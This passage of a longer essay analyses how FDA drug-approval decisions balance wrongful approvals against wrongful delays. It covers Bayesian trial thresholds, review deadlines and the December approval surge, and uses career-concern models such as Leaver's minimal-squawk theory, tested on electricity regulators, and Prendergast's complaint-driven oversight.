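Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, weigh the harm of rejecting a good device more carefully. They surveyed heart failure patients, who chose between hypothetical devices with different benefits and risks, such as an extra year of life against a higher chance of complications. From the answers they estimated how much patients would lose from a useless device and from missing a specific, limited improvement. For a trial with 600 patients in each arm, the optimal significance level was 3.2%, and the trial would detect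 an effective device 83.2% of the time. For riskier devices, or for patients who dislike risk, the optimum could fall below 2.5%. Device manufacturers and the FDA funded the study and some of their employees helped write it, so industry involvement might have been expected to produce a more lenient threshold. By this measure, the conventional 2.5% level is slightly too strict for a typical heart failure patient and about right or too lenient for a cautious one.

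Career worries can't easily explain any of these results. An official who feared blame would set a different bar for each drug, depending on how much attention a mistake would attract. But the 2.5% convention is the same for a terminal cancer and a mild complaint, and Montazerhodjat and Lo trace it to quality control in manufacturing. The convention may still protect officials, because a reviewer who applies it doesn't have to defend the choice.

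In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods in drug trials, which would let companies depart from the convention in some cases. Witold, writing on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, describes it as about 20 pages long and not binding. Its first approach is to adjust a Bayesian trial so that it keeps the usual error rate. A company and the FDA may also agree on a different approach, such as weighing the consequences of "approving an ineffective drug or of not approving an effective drug". The guidance gives this option one paragraph, and Witold doubts that anyone could plan a trial around it. A commenter on the post adds that the two sides would have to agree on priors and on the value of each outcome, and that reviewers change and bring different priors. FDA staff who took this route would have to put their names to an explicit judgement of how bad each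 mistake is for a particular disease, before knowing whether they would make either one.

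## What moved the FDA from delay toward speed

In 1993 the FDA's median approval time was 22 months for a standard drug and 14 months for a priority drug, one that offers a major advance on existing treatments. By 2003 the medians were about 12 and 6 months. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) reports these figures and notes that none of the faster review tracks formally changed the criteria for safety and effectiveness. Congress's standard of proof can explain why companies spent years on trials, but it doesn't explain why officials later reviewed the results in about half the time. The other possible explanations are staff, money and the blame officials faced for delays.

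### When to stop waiting

Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, treats drug review as a decision about when to stop waiting. A new drug will harm people at some rate that nobody knows. Trial results give a noisy reading of that rate, and each extra month lets the agency study more of them or ask for more. The agency starts with an estimate m, with variance s (a measure of how unsure it is). If the results after t months show total harm of x, Bayes' rule gives:

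estimate = (m/s + x/σ²) / (1/s + t/σ²)

variance = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in one month's results. Suppose drugs of this kind harm 10 people a month on average, with s = 4 and σ² = 16, and the results for this one are consistently 6 a month. After four months the agency's estimate is 8 and the variance has halved to 2. After a year the estimate is 7 and the variance is 1, and after three years they are 6.4 and 0.4. The first four months remove half of the original variance, while the last two years remove only 15 percent of it.

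The opposing consideration is the political payoff from approving, which Carpenter calls A. It grows with the number of patients who have no other treatment and the number of people who will lobby for them. An agency that knew the true rate of harm would approve whenever that rate was below a fixed level set by A, say 7.5. In the example, the estimate falls below 7.5 during the seventh month, but the agency does not approve yet because another month might show that the drug is worse than it looks. It waits for a lower estimate, and relaxes that requirement as the uncertainty shrinks.

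Waiting is worth this much only because approval is hard to take back. The FDA can withdraw a drug, but Carpenter assumes that this does nothing to repair the agency's reputation, since observers treat a withdrawal as proof that the approval was a mistake. For the public, though, withdrawal prevents further harm. Suppose two drugs each have 1,000 users a year for ten years. One is known to harm 1 user in 100, so it harms 100 people. The other is equally likely to be harmless or to harm 2 in 100. If a year of use is enough to find out, and the FDA then withdraws the drug if it is harmful, the second drug harms either 20 people or nobody, or 10 on average, though patients also lose any benefit of the drug if it is withdrawn. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue on these grounds that the FDA should prefer an uncertain risk to a well-established one of the same size, and that it does the reverse. Their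 argument depends on finding out quickly whether a drug is harmful, which did not happen with Vioxx.

Carpenter's model fits several facts about the agency. It predicts that very fast approvals will be rare, because the agency still has much to learn early in a review. It also predicts that some drugs will wait forever without a formal rejection, and in practice the FDA called such drugs "not approvable" and left the company free to send more data. Reviews should also be shorter where A is larger. In an earlier article, *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), Carpenter found that approval came sooner for diseases that had more press coverage, had wealthier patient organisations, or kept people in hospital longer. The hospital finding is a reason to interpret the other two with caution, because a severe disease attracts reporters and donors but also gives an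 official who cares only about the public good a reason to hurry.

The model also predicts that companies which apply often will get faster approvals, even some with a worse than average safety record. The agency has seen enough of their products to know roughly how bad they are, so it has less to gain from waiting. Carpenter cites the economist Mary Olson's study of drugs approved from 1990 to 1992, in which companies with more employees, more research spending and more applications got shorter reviews. So familiarity, like the trial costs in Carpenter and Ting's model, can make an unbiased agency appear to favour big companies.

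### AIDS and the cost of being late

*New Rules for New Drugs*, by Edgar and Rothman, describes an FDA that could leave curing disease to the National Institutes of Health and had every incentive to prefer wrongful delays to wrongful approvals. The AIDS epidemic changed this by producing patients who knew which drugs they were waiting for. Econlib recounts that in October 1988 a large group of activists demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters outside Washington, chanting "No more deaths!" Unlike the usual victims of delay, who are known only as statistics, they were still alive and could name the disease, the drugs and the agency on camera.

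The FDA responded with a fast-track system that cut months from the review of breakthrough drugs, and AIDS drugs were among the first to benefit. The Los Angeles Times article *AIDS, Industry, Congress Put FDA on a Fast Track* quotes patient advocate Vera Hassner Sharav, who said drug companies saw a "wonderful opportunity to piggyback" on the activists' demands. Others told the newspaper that the agency was answering a legitimate public demand. These views can both be right, because in Carpenter's model pressure from patients raises A whether or not a company profits from it.

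Some of the activists came to regret the result. One AIDS advocate later lamented that activists and regulators had together "unleash[ed] drugs with well-documented toxicities onto the market" without rigorous evidence that they worked. That complaint would fit an agency that had begun approving drugs too soon, but one advocate's account can't show how often this happened.

### Fees and deadlines

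AIDS patients had won faster reviews mainly for themselves. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 extended them to other diseases. Companies paid a fee with each application, and in return the FDA used the money to hire reviewers and promised decisions by a set date. Carpenter and Ting quote a news report from that year that expected the fees to raise about $300 million over five years, enough for 600 new examiners. The FDA estimated that a company might earn an average of $10 million for each extra month a drug was on the market. At that rate, the 2004 fee for a full application, $573,500, equaled less than two days of sales.

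The FDA pledged that by 1997 it would review 90 percent of standard drugs within 12 months and 90 percent of priority drugs within six. It later cut the standard goal to 10 months. These deadlines made delay much easier to see, because critics no longer had to argue about how long a review should take, as they had before 1992. "The problem is that the FDA is going to get criticized," Carpenter says in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), because investors, financial analysts and patient groups all start to weigh in as a deadline arrives. The agency also stood to lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed too many goals. In the threshold formula, the law raised b, the chance of blame for a wrongful delay, but it did so crudely, because a late decision on a useless drug counts against the agency just as much as a late decision on a good one.

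Greater blame for delay may not have made officials less careful, because the law also funded more staff. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews shortened by 3.3 months for every 100 additional FDA staff. At that rate, 300 more staff would account for the whole ten-month fall in median review time for standard drugs. The relationship can't hold indefinitely, but it suggests that much of the old delay was time applications spent waiting for reviewers, which an agency can reduce without lowering its standards. The amount of funding also appeared to matter much more than its source, which somewhat weakens the charge that industry money bought speed by making reviewers compliant.

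But the deadlines themselves also affected when drugs were approved. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the hazard of approval, which is the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved that month. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, the hazard in month six was eight times that in month four, and by month eight it had dropped nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before the law. For standard drugs, the peak came in month 12 while the deadline was 12 months, and month 10 became a peak when the deadline moved to 10. Changing the deadline would not change how hard the science was, so this is about as clear as evidence from records gets that officials were working to the date.

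### Whether the deadlines let bad drugs through

In a 2008 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn made the first attempt to connect the deadlines with safety. They compared drugs approved just before a deadline with other drugs approved under the same law. Of the deadline drugs, 14 percent were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a "black box" warning, the most serious kind the FDA puts on a label, compared with 3 percent of the rest.

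The FDA objected at once. Janet Woodcock, who directed its drug evaluation, said in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready." Agency staff said they could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director, also objected that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline. If so, the comparison group would be unusual, since approval near the deadline would be normal.

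Carpenter published a correction that July, admitting he had missed "four or five" black box warnings and saying the FDA had missed a number of them too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new rates as 15 percent of 88 deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others. The gap remained, but those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the ratio substantially.

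The 2012 study covered a longer period and more outcomes. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. They also had more safety alerts. The standard errors imply a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for the first ratio and 1.5 to 32 for the second, so an effect in this direction is likely, but its size is very uncertain. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the problems arise at the end of a review, when staff settle the wording of the label and consult outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff had complained of rushing to finish labels. Drugs under the deadline regime were also less likely to go before an advisory committee.

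This does not prove that haste caused harm, for two reasons. First, drugs were not assigned to the deadline at random, and a drug with awkward results may take until the last week because of those results. Carpenter and colleagues matched drugs on observable traits to reduce this risk, but they could not match them on reviewers' private doubts. Second, the deadline requires a decision, which need not be an approval. A worried official can meet it by asking the company for more data, which, as Carpenter and colleagues point out, shifts the work to the company and carries much less risk to the agency's reputation. An agency that feared wrongful approvals above everything would presumably have issued a rush of refusals. Nardinelli and co-authors in 2008 and Schick and co-authors in 2017 have also challenged the robustness of the original finding.

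In 2013 Olson studied the question again, using 381 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004. According to Viscusi and Zeckhauser's summary of the study, doctors, patients and companies reported an average of 308 adverse reactions per drug in the first two years, including 56 deaths. A few drugs accounted for much of this. Reactions were less common for drugs with a long FDA review, and for drugs sold for a long time in another country before reaching the United States. The share of new drugs launched first in the United States rose from 28 percent before the 1992 law to 50 percent after 1997. Ending the drug lag therefore meant that the FDA had fewer warnings from abroad, like the one about practolol, however careful its reviewers were.

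The law may also have changed what companies submitted, and Carpenter and Ting found a hint that this worked in the other direction. Suppose a company's private knowledge of its product is equivalent to either three successes in eight trials or two in eight, and the regulator requires an expected success rate above 0.39. After one more success, the better product has a rate of 4/9, or 0.44, and the weaker one 3/9, or 0.33. The public record is the same for both, so the regulator must guess from the company's behaviour. At this early stage it is warier of small companies, which are tempted to skip further trials. Now suppose instead that the first trial failed and the company paid for a second, which succeeded. If trials are expensive, the regulator trusts the company, because only one with good private information would have continued, but continuing is weak evidence if trials are cheap.

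This is why, after a long development, the model predicts more wrongful approvals for small companies than for large ones. The data fit this odd prediction better than the obvious one. Among drugs from experienced companies with more than ten years of development, a one-standard-deviation increase in experience was associated with a 9 percentage point fall in later withdrawals from foreign markets, which is nearly the entire withdrawal rate. This effect is suspiciously large, but it has the same sign in a separate set of 196 drugs that GAO had checked for serious label changes. For short developments, the predicted advantage of large companies was statistically significant only in a subsample of 18 drugs.

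Carpenter and Ting then applied the same reasoning to the 1992 law. When applying is costly, an application signals the company's confidence in its drug, and the regulator can give that signal too much weight. Faster reviews made applying cheaper and should therefore have made the regulator more sceptical. Shorter approval times were associated with fewer wrongful approvals, but the association was clear on only one measure, the number of FDA-approved drugs that never entered five or more other developed countries. Companies may have had commercial reasons for staying out of those countries, and tests for drug hazards were improving over the same years. The result is compatible with the deadline studies, because drugs approved near a deadline could be riskier than other drugs approved in the same period even if the average drug was safer than before.

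### December

If officials can meet a deadline by refusing a drug, it is odd that they rush to approve. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) offer an explanation in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, for which they looked for surges in approvals that no legal deadline required. They collected 3,312 approvals from the United States and 4,871 from the European Union, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea, going back to 1980. December had 15 percent of the American approvals and 21 percent of the others, compared with the 8.3 percent expected if approvals were spread evenly across months. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month, in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

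No regulator in the study had a formal year-end quota, and the FDA reports its output by a fiscal year that ends in September. Cohen and colleagues conclude that staff like to finish pending work before a new period begins. The December surge was larger when there had been few approvals earlier in the year. Drugs approved in these busy periods later had more adverse reports, including more deaths, even after allowing for the disease, market size and priority status. They were not chemically more novel than other drugs, and American companies did not time their applications to land in December. The haste favours approval because the number of new drugs is visible immediately and outsiders use it to compare regulators, while side effects may take years to appear.

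Of all the evidence on the FDA, the December approvals come closest to showing what happens when an official's incentives change but the drug does not. The approval standard seems to become more lenient, even though the agency is known for being too strict. Cohen and colleagues put the toll at 1,400 to 9,000 lives a year, using what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They could not count the patients whom the extra approvals helped, so they leave open whether the public lost overall. If regulators are too strict for most of the year, the December standard might be about right, though the date would still be a poor reason to relax it.

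### Whether the faster agency did more good than harm

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, tried to weigh the 1992 law's overall benefits and harms. They used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate that earlier access was worth $7 to $11 billion to producers and $7 to $20 billion to consumers. The combined gain converts to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years by their estimate. They compared this with a loss of 56,000 life-years from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, which they called an extreme upper bound because they attributed every withdrawal to the law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

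The bound is less extreme than it sounds because it relies on voluntary reports of side effects, which miss most cases and attribute only about 1,350 deaths to Vioxx. The FDA epidemiologist's disputed estimate was 27,000 to 55,000. If each death meant 16 lost years of life, about what Philipson and colleagues assumed for Vioxx, that estimate implies a loss of 430,000 to 880,000 life-years. This is more than the entire benefit they credit to the law, so whether the law's net effect appears positive or negative can depend on one drug.

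It is debatable whether the harm from Vioxx should count against the law. The drug's danger took years to emerge, so a few more months reviewing the original application might well have revealed nothing, and a slower FDA might have made the same mistake. The law looks clearly beneficial if Vioxx is left out, at least on the estimates of Philipson and colleagues, but disastrous if all the harm from Vioxx is included.

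### Which way the agency leans now

The FDA's move toward speed was never steady. In 2001, drug makers saw a "new caution" at the agency, which had approved nine new drugs, compared with 16 by the same point a year earlier, according to California Healthline's *Do Slower Drug Approval Times Signal A 'Cautious' FDA?*. The complaint returned after the Vioxx withdrawal in 2004. The FDA sent 36 "approvable" letters, which ask a company for something more before approval, in the 21 months from January 2006, compared with 35 in the four years from 2001 to 2004, Pharmaceutical Executive reported. People in the industry disagreed about whether officials had raised their standards or were waiting for the political controversy to pass. In 2008, the agency also began to follow the review deadlines less strictly.

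Since 2025 the signals have been even more mixed. In March 2025 the health department announced that the FDA would lose about 3,500 staff, though it said the cuts would spare reviewers and inspectors. In June the FDA introduced a national priority voucher, which promises selected companies a decision in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. The cautious agency Carpenter describes would almost never approve anything that early. In July the FDA began to publish its rejection letters, starting with about 200 old ones for products it had since approved, and in September it said it would release new letters soon after sending them. Because publication exposes poor reasons to criticism and makes well-reasoned refusals easier to defend, it should push officials toward refusals they can justify, but not necessarily toward approval.

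Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease with well-organised patient families, has produced disputes over both approvals and refusals. In 2024 a senior FDA official overruled the agency's own reviewers to widen the approval of Elevidys, a gene therapy from Sarepta, although its main trial had missed its goal. In 2025 two teenage patients died of liver failure. That July the agency asked Sarepta to stop all shipments, then let them resume ten days later for patients who could still walk, and in November it restricted the label to that group. Yet the FDA has twice refused Capricor's cell therapy for the same disease. Neither a fixed fear of wrongful approvals nor simple surrender to patients and companies explains both the wider Elevidys approval and the Capricor refusals. The old criticism that the FDA reliably errs toward refusal described the early 1970s fairly well, but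 it is a poor guide to the agency's future decisions.

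## How concern for reputation biases a well-meaning official

In the threshold formula, a and b were the chances that a mistake brings blame, but the formula did not specify who does the blaming or why the official minds it. Since the early 1980s, economists have built models that specify both. Most officials in these models take no bribes and want to decide correctly, but they also want other people to think they are good at the job. *Career concerns* are the effect of that wish on their current conduct. Those other people may be future employers, superiors or professional peers, and what they can see largely determines whether career concerns make an official more diligent or more biased.

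### Working hard to look able

Most of this work starts from a model that Bengt Holmström published in 1982. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole 1993) gives a two-period version. A manager on a fixed salary produces a result equal to ability plus effort. Nobody, including the manager, knows the manager's ability. Employers see the result but not the effort, and next year they will pay what they then believe the manager's ability is worth. Extra effort today therefore looks like ability and raises next year's pay.

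Employers know that every manager works harder to look able, so they subtract the effort they expect. Managers still can't stop, because anyone who slackened would get a worse result and look less able. Each manager raises effort until its marginal cost equals the weight the manager places on next year's pay. If next year counts as much as this one, that amount of effort is also socially efficient.

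When results also depend on luck, the incentive fades over a career. Suppose ability has a variance of 1 across managers, and luck adds noise with a variance of 1 each year. By Bayes' rule, employers attribute half of a surprisingly good first year to ability. By the tenth year, they have seen nine earlier results and the variance of their estimate of ability has fallen to a tenth, so they attribute only one eleventh of a surprise to ability. A bad year therefore harms a veteran's reputation much less than a newcomer's.

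Tirole lists four conditions for career concerns to motivate government officials. The people who promote, hire or vote must be able to see an official's performance, and that performance must reveal something about the official's ability in later jobs. The official must also care about the future and not find it too hard to impress people. Safety inspectors' performance is hard to see, because the best result is that no accident happens, and a year without accidents may reflect good inspection or luck. Holmström's model has only one measure of performance, and more of it is always better, so the model can explain how hard officials work but not why they would prefer one kind of mistake to the other.

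### Agencies with several vague missions

Tirole then changes the model so that the result is ability *multiplied* by effort. An official's ability now shows only in tasks the official takes seriously. If observers expect an official to ignore a task, they learn nothing from its result and give no credit for it, so the official is right to ignore it. If they expect effort, they learn from the result, so the effort is worthwhile. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. Tirole's example is a student who could study mathematics or Latin. The two may be equally hard and useful, but if universities select on mathematics grades, good students neglect Latin, and universities can then learn little from Latin grades about who is good.

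In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) apply the theory of career concerns to government agencies and conclude that pursuing several missions weakens officials' incentives. To illustrate with Tirole's formulas, suppose that average ability is 1, that ability and the luck in each task all have a variance of 1, and that the official has one unit of effort. If the official puts it all into one task, a little extra effort raises expected perceived ability by half as much. If the official divides it equally between two tasks, the same extra effort raises expected perceived ability by only a third as much, because effort split between two tasks reveals less about ability than full effort on one.

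The incentive is weaker still when outsiders don't know which mission an official is pursuing. Dewatripont and his co-authors call this a *fuzzy mission*. If an inspectorate must both keep food safe and keep plants running, an inspector who catches few hazards may be bad at catching them or may have been concentrating on the second task. Outsiders can't tell which, so they give only partial credit for a good result and partial blame for a poor one, and neither matters much to the inspector's career. Dewatripont and colleagues find that specialisation strengthens incentives and that professional training gives an agency a sense of mission. They also expect agencies with several missions to receive less autonomy.

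This theory explains neglect better than it predicts what officials will neglect. As Tirole acknowledges, several patterns of effort can be stable, and which one an agency adopts may depend on the wording of a law, a forceful leader or the staff's profession. At the US Federal Trade Commission, for example, lawyers may want to impress law firms, while economists may want to impress other economists. An agency that neglects hazards will inspect too weakly, which is one form of deference, and one that neglects speed will build up a backlog. But an official can neglect either task and still have the right approval threshold.

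### A firm that exposes only one kind of mistake

Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, explains how the wish to look competent can push decisions in one direction. The phrase "minimal squawk" came from George Hilton, who argued in 1972 that regulators pacified firms in the hope of getting jobs in the industry. By Leaver's time, legislation had mostly stopped staff from moving between regulators and the firms they regulate (the *revolving door*), so she replaced the hope of an industry job with a general concern for reputation. She uses *minimal squawk* behaviour to mean taking decisions that keep interested parties quiet and mistakes out of public view. She quotes a British health service manager with nearly twenty years' service who had "no intentions of falling over and making a mistake that someone can criticize".

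Leaver's model has a regulator, a firm and an audience of future employers or peers. The firm's costs are low or high with equal probability, and only the firm knows which. The regulator can be tough, for example by opening a review to cut the firm's prices, which is right if costs are low. It can also be generous and leave prices alone, which is right if costs are high. The firm always prefers generosity. Before deciding, the regulator receives a private signal about costs. An able regulator's signal is right more often than a less able one's. Regulators know their own type, but the audience knows only that the types are equally common.

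The regulator's payoff has two parts:

payoff = W (if the decision is correct) + δ × perceived ability

W is the regulator's satisfaction from getting the decision right. Perceived ability is the probability the audience assigns to the regulator being the able type, and δ measures how much the regulator cares about perceived ability.

The firm moves first by announcing which decisions it will publicise. Its best policy is to publicise tough decisions when its costs are actually high and otherwise say nothing. The audience can therefore infer that a tough decision was right if the firm stays silent, but it never finds out whether a generous decision was right.

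Suppose able regulators' signals are right 90% of the time and less able regulators' signals 60%, and the audience believes that both types follow their signals. Bayes' rule then gives:

| What the audience sees | Calculation | Perceived ability |
|---|---|---|
| Toughness that was correct | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) | 0.6 |
| Toughness that the firm exposes as a mistake | 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.2 |
| Generosity | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) | 0.5 |

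A less able regulator whose signal favours toughness has a 60% chance of being right by following it. Toughness therefore gives an expected perceived ability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44, while generosity guarantees 0.5. Choosing generosity against the signal cuts the chance of a correct decision from 0.6 to 0.4, an expected loss of 0.2W. The regulator chooses generosity to protect their reputation when the reputational gain of 0.06δ exceeds this loss, which requires δ to be greater than about 3.3W.

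An able regulator with the same signal expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56 from being tough, more than the 0.5 from being generous. The firm's threat gives this regulator a chance to demonstrate ability. When the signal favours generosity, both types of regulator do best by being generous.

If θ₁ is the accuracy of able regulators and θ₂ that of less able ones, the critical value of δ is:

δ* = 2W(2θ₂ − 1)(2 − θ₁ − θ₂)(θ₁ + θ₂) / (θ₁ − θ₂)²

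The result depends heavily on the difference in accuracy, which is squared in the denominator. If less able regulators were right 75% of the time instead of 60%, the critical value would be about 26W. Officials of similar ability have little reason to hide, because a single mistake is weak evidence of which type they are.

### Why the less able hide only some of the time

Less able regulators won't always be generous, even if δ is above the critical value. If they were, only able regulators would ever be tough, and the audience would treat toughness as proof of ability, even when the firm exposed it as a mistake. Perceived ability would be 1 after toughness and only 1/3 after generosity, so every less able regulator would want to be tough.

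The stable outcome is a *mixed equilibrium*, in which less able regulators sometimes ignore a signal for toughness and act generously. The more often they do this, the less able generous regulators appear and the more able tough ones appear, until less able regulators with that signal are indifferent between the two choices. With accuracies of 0.9 for able regulators and 0.6 for less able ones, and δ = 5W, the less able ignore about 4% of the signals that favour toughness. Their perceived ability is then about 0.49 after generosity, against an expected 0.45 after toughness. The reputational gain from generosity, 0.04 × 5W, equals the 0.2W they lose by ignoring the signal.

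However much these regulators care about reputation, they never avoid acting on more than about 13% of such signals in this example. The share would approach one half only if able regulators were almost always right and less able ones were right barely more than half the time. The harm per case is also modest, because the regulators who behave this way are the ones with the least reliable judgement. Each signal they don't act on lowers the chance of a correct decision by 20 percentage points, whereas the same behaviour in an able regulator would lower it by 80. Leaver's model therefore shows that honest officials can be biased, but the bias need not be large.

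### The same model with the critics on the other side

The same reasoning applies when the hidden mistakes are overly strict ones. Suppose the official is a drug reviewer, and injured patients and congressional committees expose wrongful approvals while nobody exposes wrongful delays. The reviewer's perceived ability is now 0.6 after an approval that turns out well, 0.2 after one that turns out badly, and 0.5 after a refusal. A less able reviewer whose evidence favours approval expects a perceived ability of 0.44 from approving and 0.5 from refusing, and starts to refuse despite the evidence when δ passes the same threshold of 3.3W. The result is excessive caution. The FDA's commissioner described roughly this situation in 1974, when Congress held hearings only about approvals.

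Leaver also proves this reversed case, but the firm in her model never chooses it because it wants generosity, so someone else has to expose the mistakes. If the audience learns about both kinds of mistake, the bias disappears. A less able official then expects a perceived ability of 0.44 from following the signal and 0.36 from going against it, so concern for reputation gives the official no reason to go against it. The bias also disappears if the audience never learns about either kind, because perceived ability is then 0.5 whatever the official does. This matches the earlier formula, in which only the gap between a and b produced bias.

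Leaver assumes that the two states are equally likely, which is a poor fit for most safety work. If one product in ten were dangerous, a less able inspector's warning signal would be right only one time in seven. Whether to act on it would depend on how the harm from wrongful approval compares with the harm from wrongful delay, but in the model all mistakes are equally bad. The model's firm can prove the truth at once and cannot lie about it, whereas the harm from Vioxx took years to establish. The model includes only one interested party. Leaver expects the bias to shrink as more informed groups join in, although environmental and consumer groups may struggle to organise.

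### A test on electricity regulators

Leaver tested the model on the state commissions that regulate American electric utilities. A commission was tough if it filed for a review that could lower a utility's rates, and generous if it left the rates alone. Reviews take place in public hearings with cost data and testimony, so an unnecessary one is easy to notice. But a utility whose costs are falling has no reason to point out that the commission hasn't filed for a review.

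She couldn't observe how much commissioners cared about reputation, so she used the length of their terms. In her account, a commissioner enjoys the satisfaction of a correct decision until the end of the term and the benefits of a good reputation afterwards. With a term of T years and an interest rate of i, the weight on reputation is:

δ = 1 / [(1 + i)^(T+1) − 1]

At 5% interest, δ is about 3.6 for a four-year term and 2.5 for a six-year term. If W is 1, the less able regulator in the worked example would sometimes hide under the four-year term but not the six-year one. Longer terms should therefore lead to more reviews, but only when a utility's costs are falling, because that is when toughness is warranted.

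The rival theory is that regulators take bribes. In Leaver's version, a firm pays the regulator to be generous when the firm's costs are low. A long term gives the two time to build trust, which makes bribery cheaper, so longer terms should mean fewer reviews when costs fall, the opposite of what the reputation theory predicts.

The main sample covers 99 utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Five of those states changed the length of commissioners' terms, and the average in that group fell from 6.6 years to 4.8. Pennsylvania made the largest change, from ten years to five in 1986. The share of utilities facing a new review fell from 64% to 5% in these states, and from 57% to 24% in states that kept long terms. The drop was 26 percentage points larger where terms had changed, but with a standard error of nearly 15 points, this comparison alone is only suggestive.

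Leaver's regressions also control for characteristics of the utilities, commissions and states. They imply that lengthening a term from five years to six raises the yearly chance of a review by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase is 12 points where operating costs have fallen most steeply and zero where they have risen most. This pattern matters more than the average, because a commission that simply liked reviews would hold more of them regardless of costs. Most of the regressions show the pattern, but it is not statistically significant in the simplest models that compared each utility only with itself. Those models can estimate the effect of term length only from the few states that changed it.

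The evidence did not support the bribery theory, since longer terms never significantly reduced reviews. Leaver (2009), the published version, also rejects the theory. But the records often omitted whether the commission or the utility had asked for a review, and utilities ask for reviews when they want to charge more. To check whether utilities' requests explained the result, Leaver looked at prices. If they did, longer terms should have raised household bills. Instead, each extra year of term was associated with a fall in household prices of about 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour.

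Leaver converts this to a saving of about $20 per household a year, which is probably too high. The calculation uses 105 million BTU (about 30,800 kilowatt-hours) of electricity per household, which looks like a figure for all household fuels. A home that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would save less than $7.

Commissioners with longer terms might also hold more reviews because they have had time to learn the job. Leaver's best evidence against this comes from 11 states that shortened terms between 1976 and 1988. Reviews dropped by about 20 percentage points around the change, with no clear trend before or after. Loss of experience should have reduced reviews gradually, as new commissioners arrived, whereas a closer end date affects serving commissioners immediately. Learning is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though the sample is only 11 states and Leaver had no records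 that followed individual commissioners. The data also can't show what commissioners were thinking, so the evidence against bribery as the main motive is stronger than the evidence for minimal squawk.

### Whether longer terms would help

Governments often shorten officials' terms to prevent corruption, but Leaver's results suggest that this can backfire. After the governor of the Bank of Italy faced allegations of insider dealing and abuse of office in 2005, Italy's economy minister proposed limiting the governor's term to five years. Leaver warns that this could make a bank supervisor more anxious to avoid criticism from banks. She recommends longer terms, and appointing some older career civil servants and fewer mid-career professionals who will soon need another job. She does not recommend jobs for life, because she can't rule out from her data that bribery becomes a problem when firms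 and regulators deal with each other for decades.

The FDA's experience suggests that tenure doesn't always free officials from concern for their reputation. In Leaver's formula, the weight on reputation approaches zero as the term gets longer, because the rewards of a good reputation arrive only after the official leaves. Henry Miller complained that his FDA colleagues avoided blame even though they had lifetime tenure. If he was right, they cared what colleagues, superiors and Congress thought of them while they were still in the job. Longer terms should therefore reduce bias most among officials who worry mainly about their next job, and much less among those who fear a congressional hearing.

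### Complaints from people who want a yes

In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, Prendergast (2003) models an agency that uses complaints to find mistakes. An official decides whether a client gets a benefit, such as a residence permit. A client who is wrongly refused will complain, but one who wrongly gets the benefit will keep quiet. If superiors mainly investigate complaints, the official can avoid trouble by saying yes. Prendergast cites a press report from 2000 that American tax investigations fell sharply after Congress increased its oversight of the tax agency, because auditors feared for their jobs.

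Suppose the official's information is right with probability q and currently favours refusal. A refusal will be wrong with probability 1 − q, and the client will then complain. Let r be the chance that superiors investigate a complaint, and v the chance that they audit a case in which the client got the benefit and said nothing. Either way, an official whom they find to be wrong pays the same penalty. The official will refuse honestly only if:

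(1 − q)r ≤ qv

If q is 0.8, superiors can investigate complaints at most four times as often as they audit approvals that draw no complaint. An agency that investigates every complaint must therefore audit at least a quarter of those approvals. If it can audit only a tenth of them, it must ignore at least 60% of complaints. All the ignored complaints are justified, because clients in this model complain only when the official was wrong.

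Prendergast concludes that some faults of bureaucracies may be sensible responses to this problem. Agencies disregard legitimate complaints and check routine cases that hardly need it, because otherwise their officials would give in. They also take too long to decide. If more time raises q from 0.8 to 0.9, the agency can investigate complaints nine times as often as quiet approvals without tempting officials to say yes. So an agency may be slow to protect honest refusals, which outsiders could easily mistake for excessive caution.

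Prendergast (2002), in *Consumers and Agency Problems*, finds that client feedback, such as complaints, improves decisions when clients want what the public wants but can reduce overall welfare when the two disagree. A safety regulator's client is a firm that wants approval, which suggests that inspectors will defer to it. But other people can complain too. The early warnings about the Sturgis formula plant came from a whistleblower and from someone who complained about a sick infant, neither of whom wanted a more lenient inspector. The 2003 model fits best where a wrongful approval hurts people who can't trace the harm.

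Prendergast also assumes that an investigation always finds the truth, so a client has no reason to contest a correct decision. But a company with lawyers and a large investment in a product may well complain about a correct refusal, hoping a superior will mistakenly overturn it. Complaints would then be weaker evidence of mistakes, and ignoring some of them would harm the agency less.

### Copying the consensus

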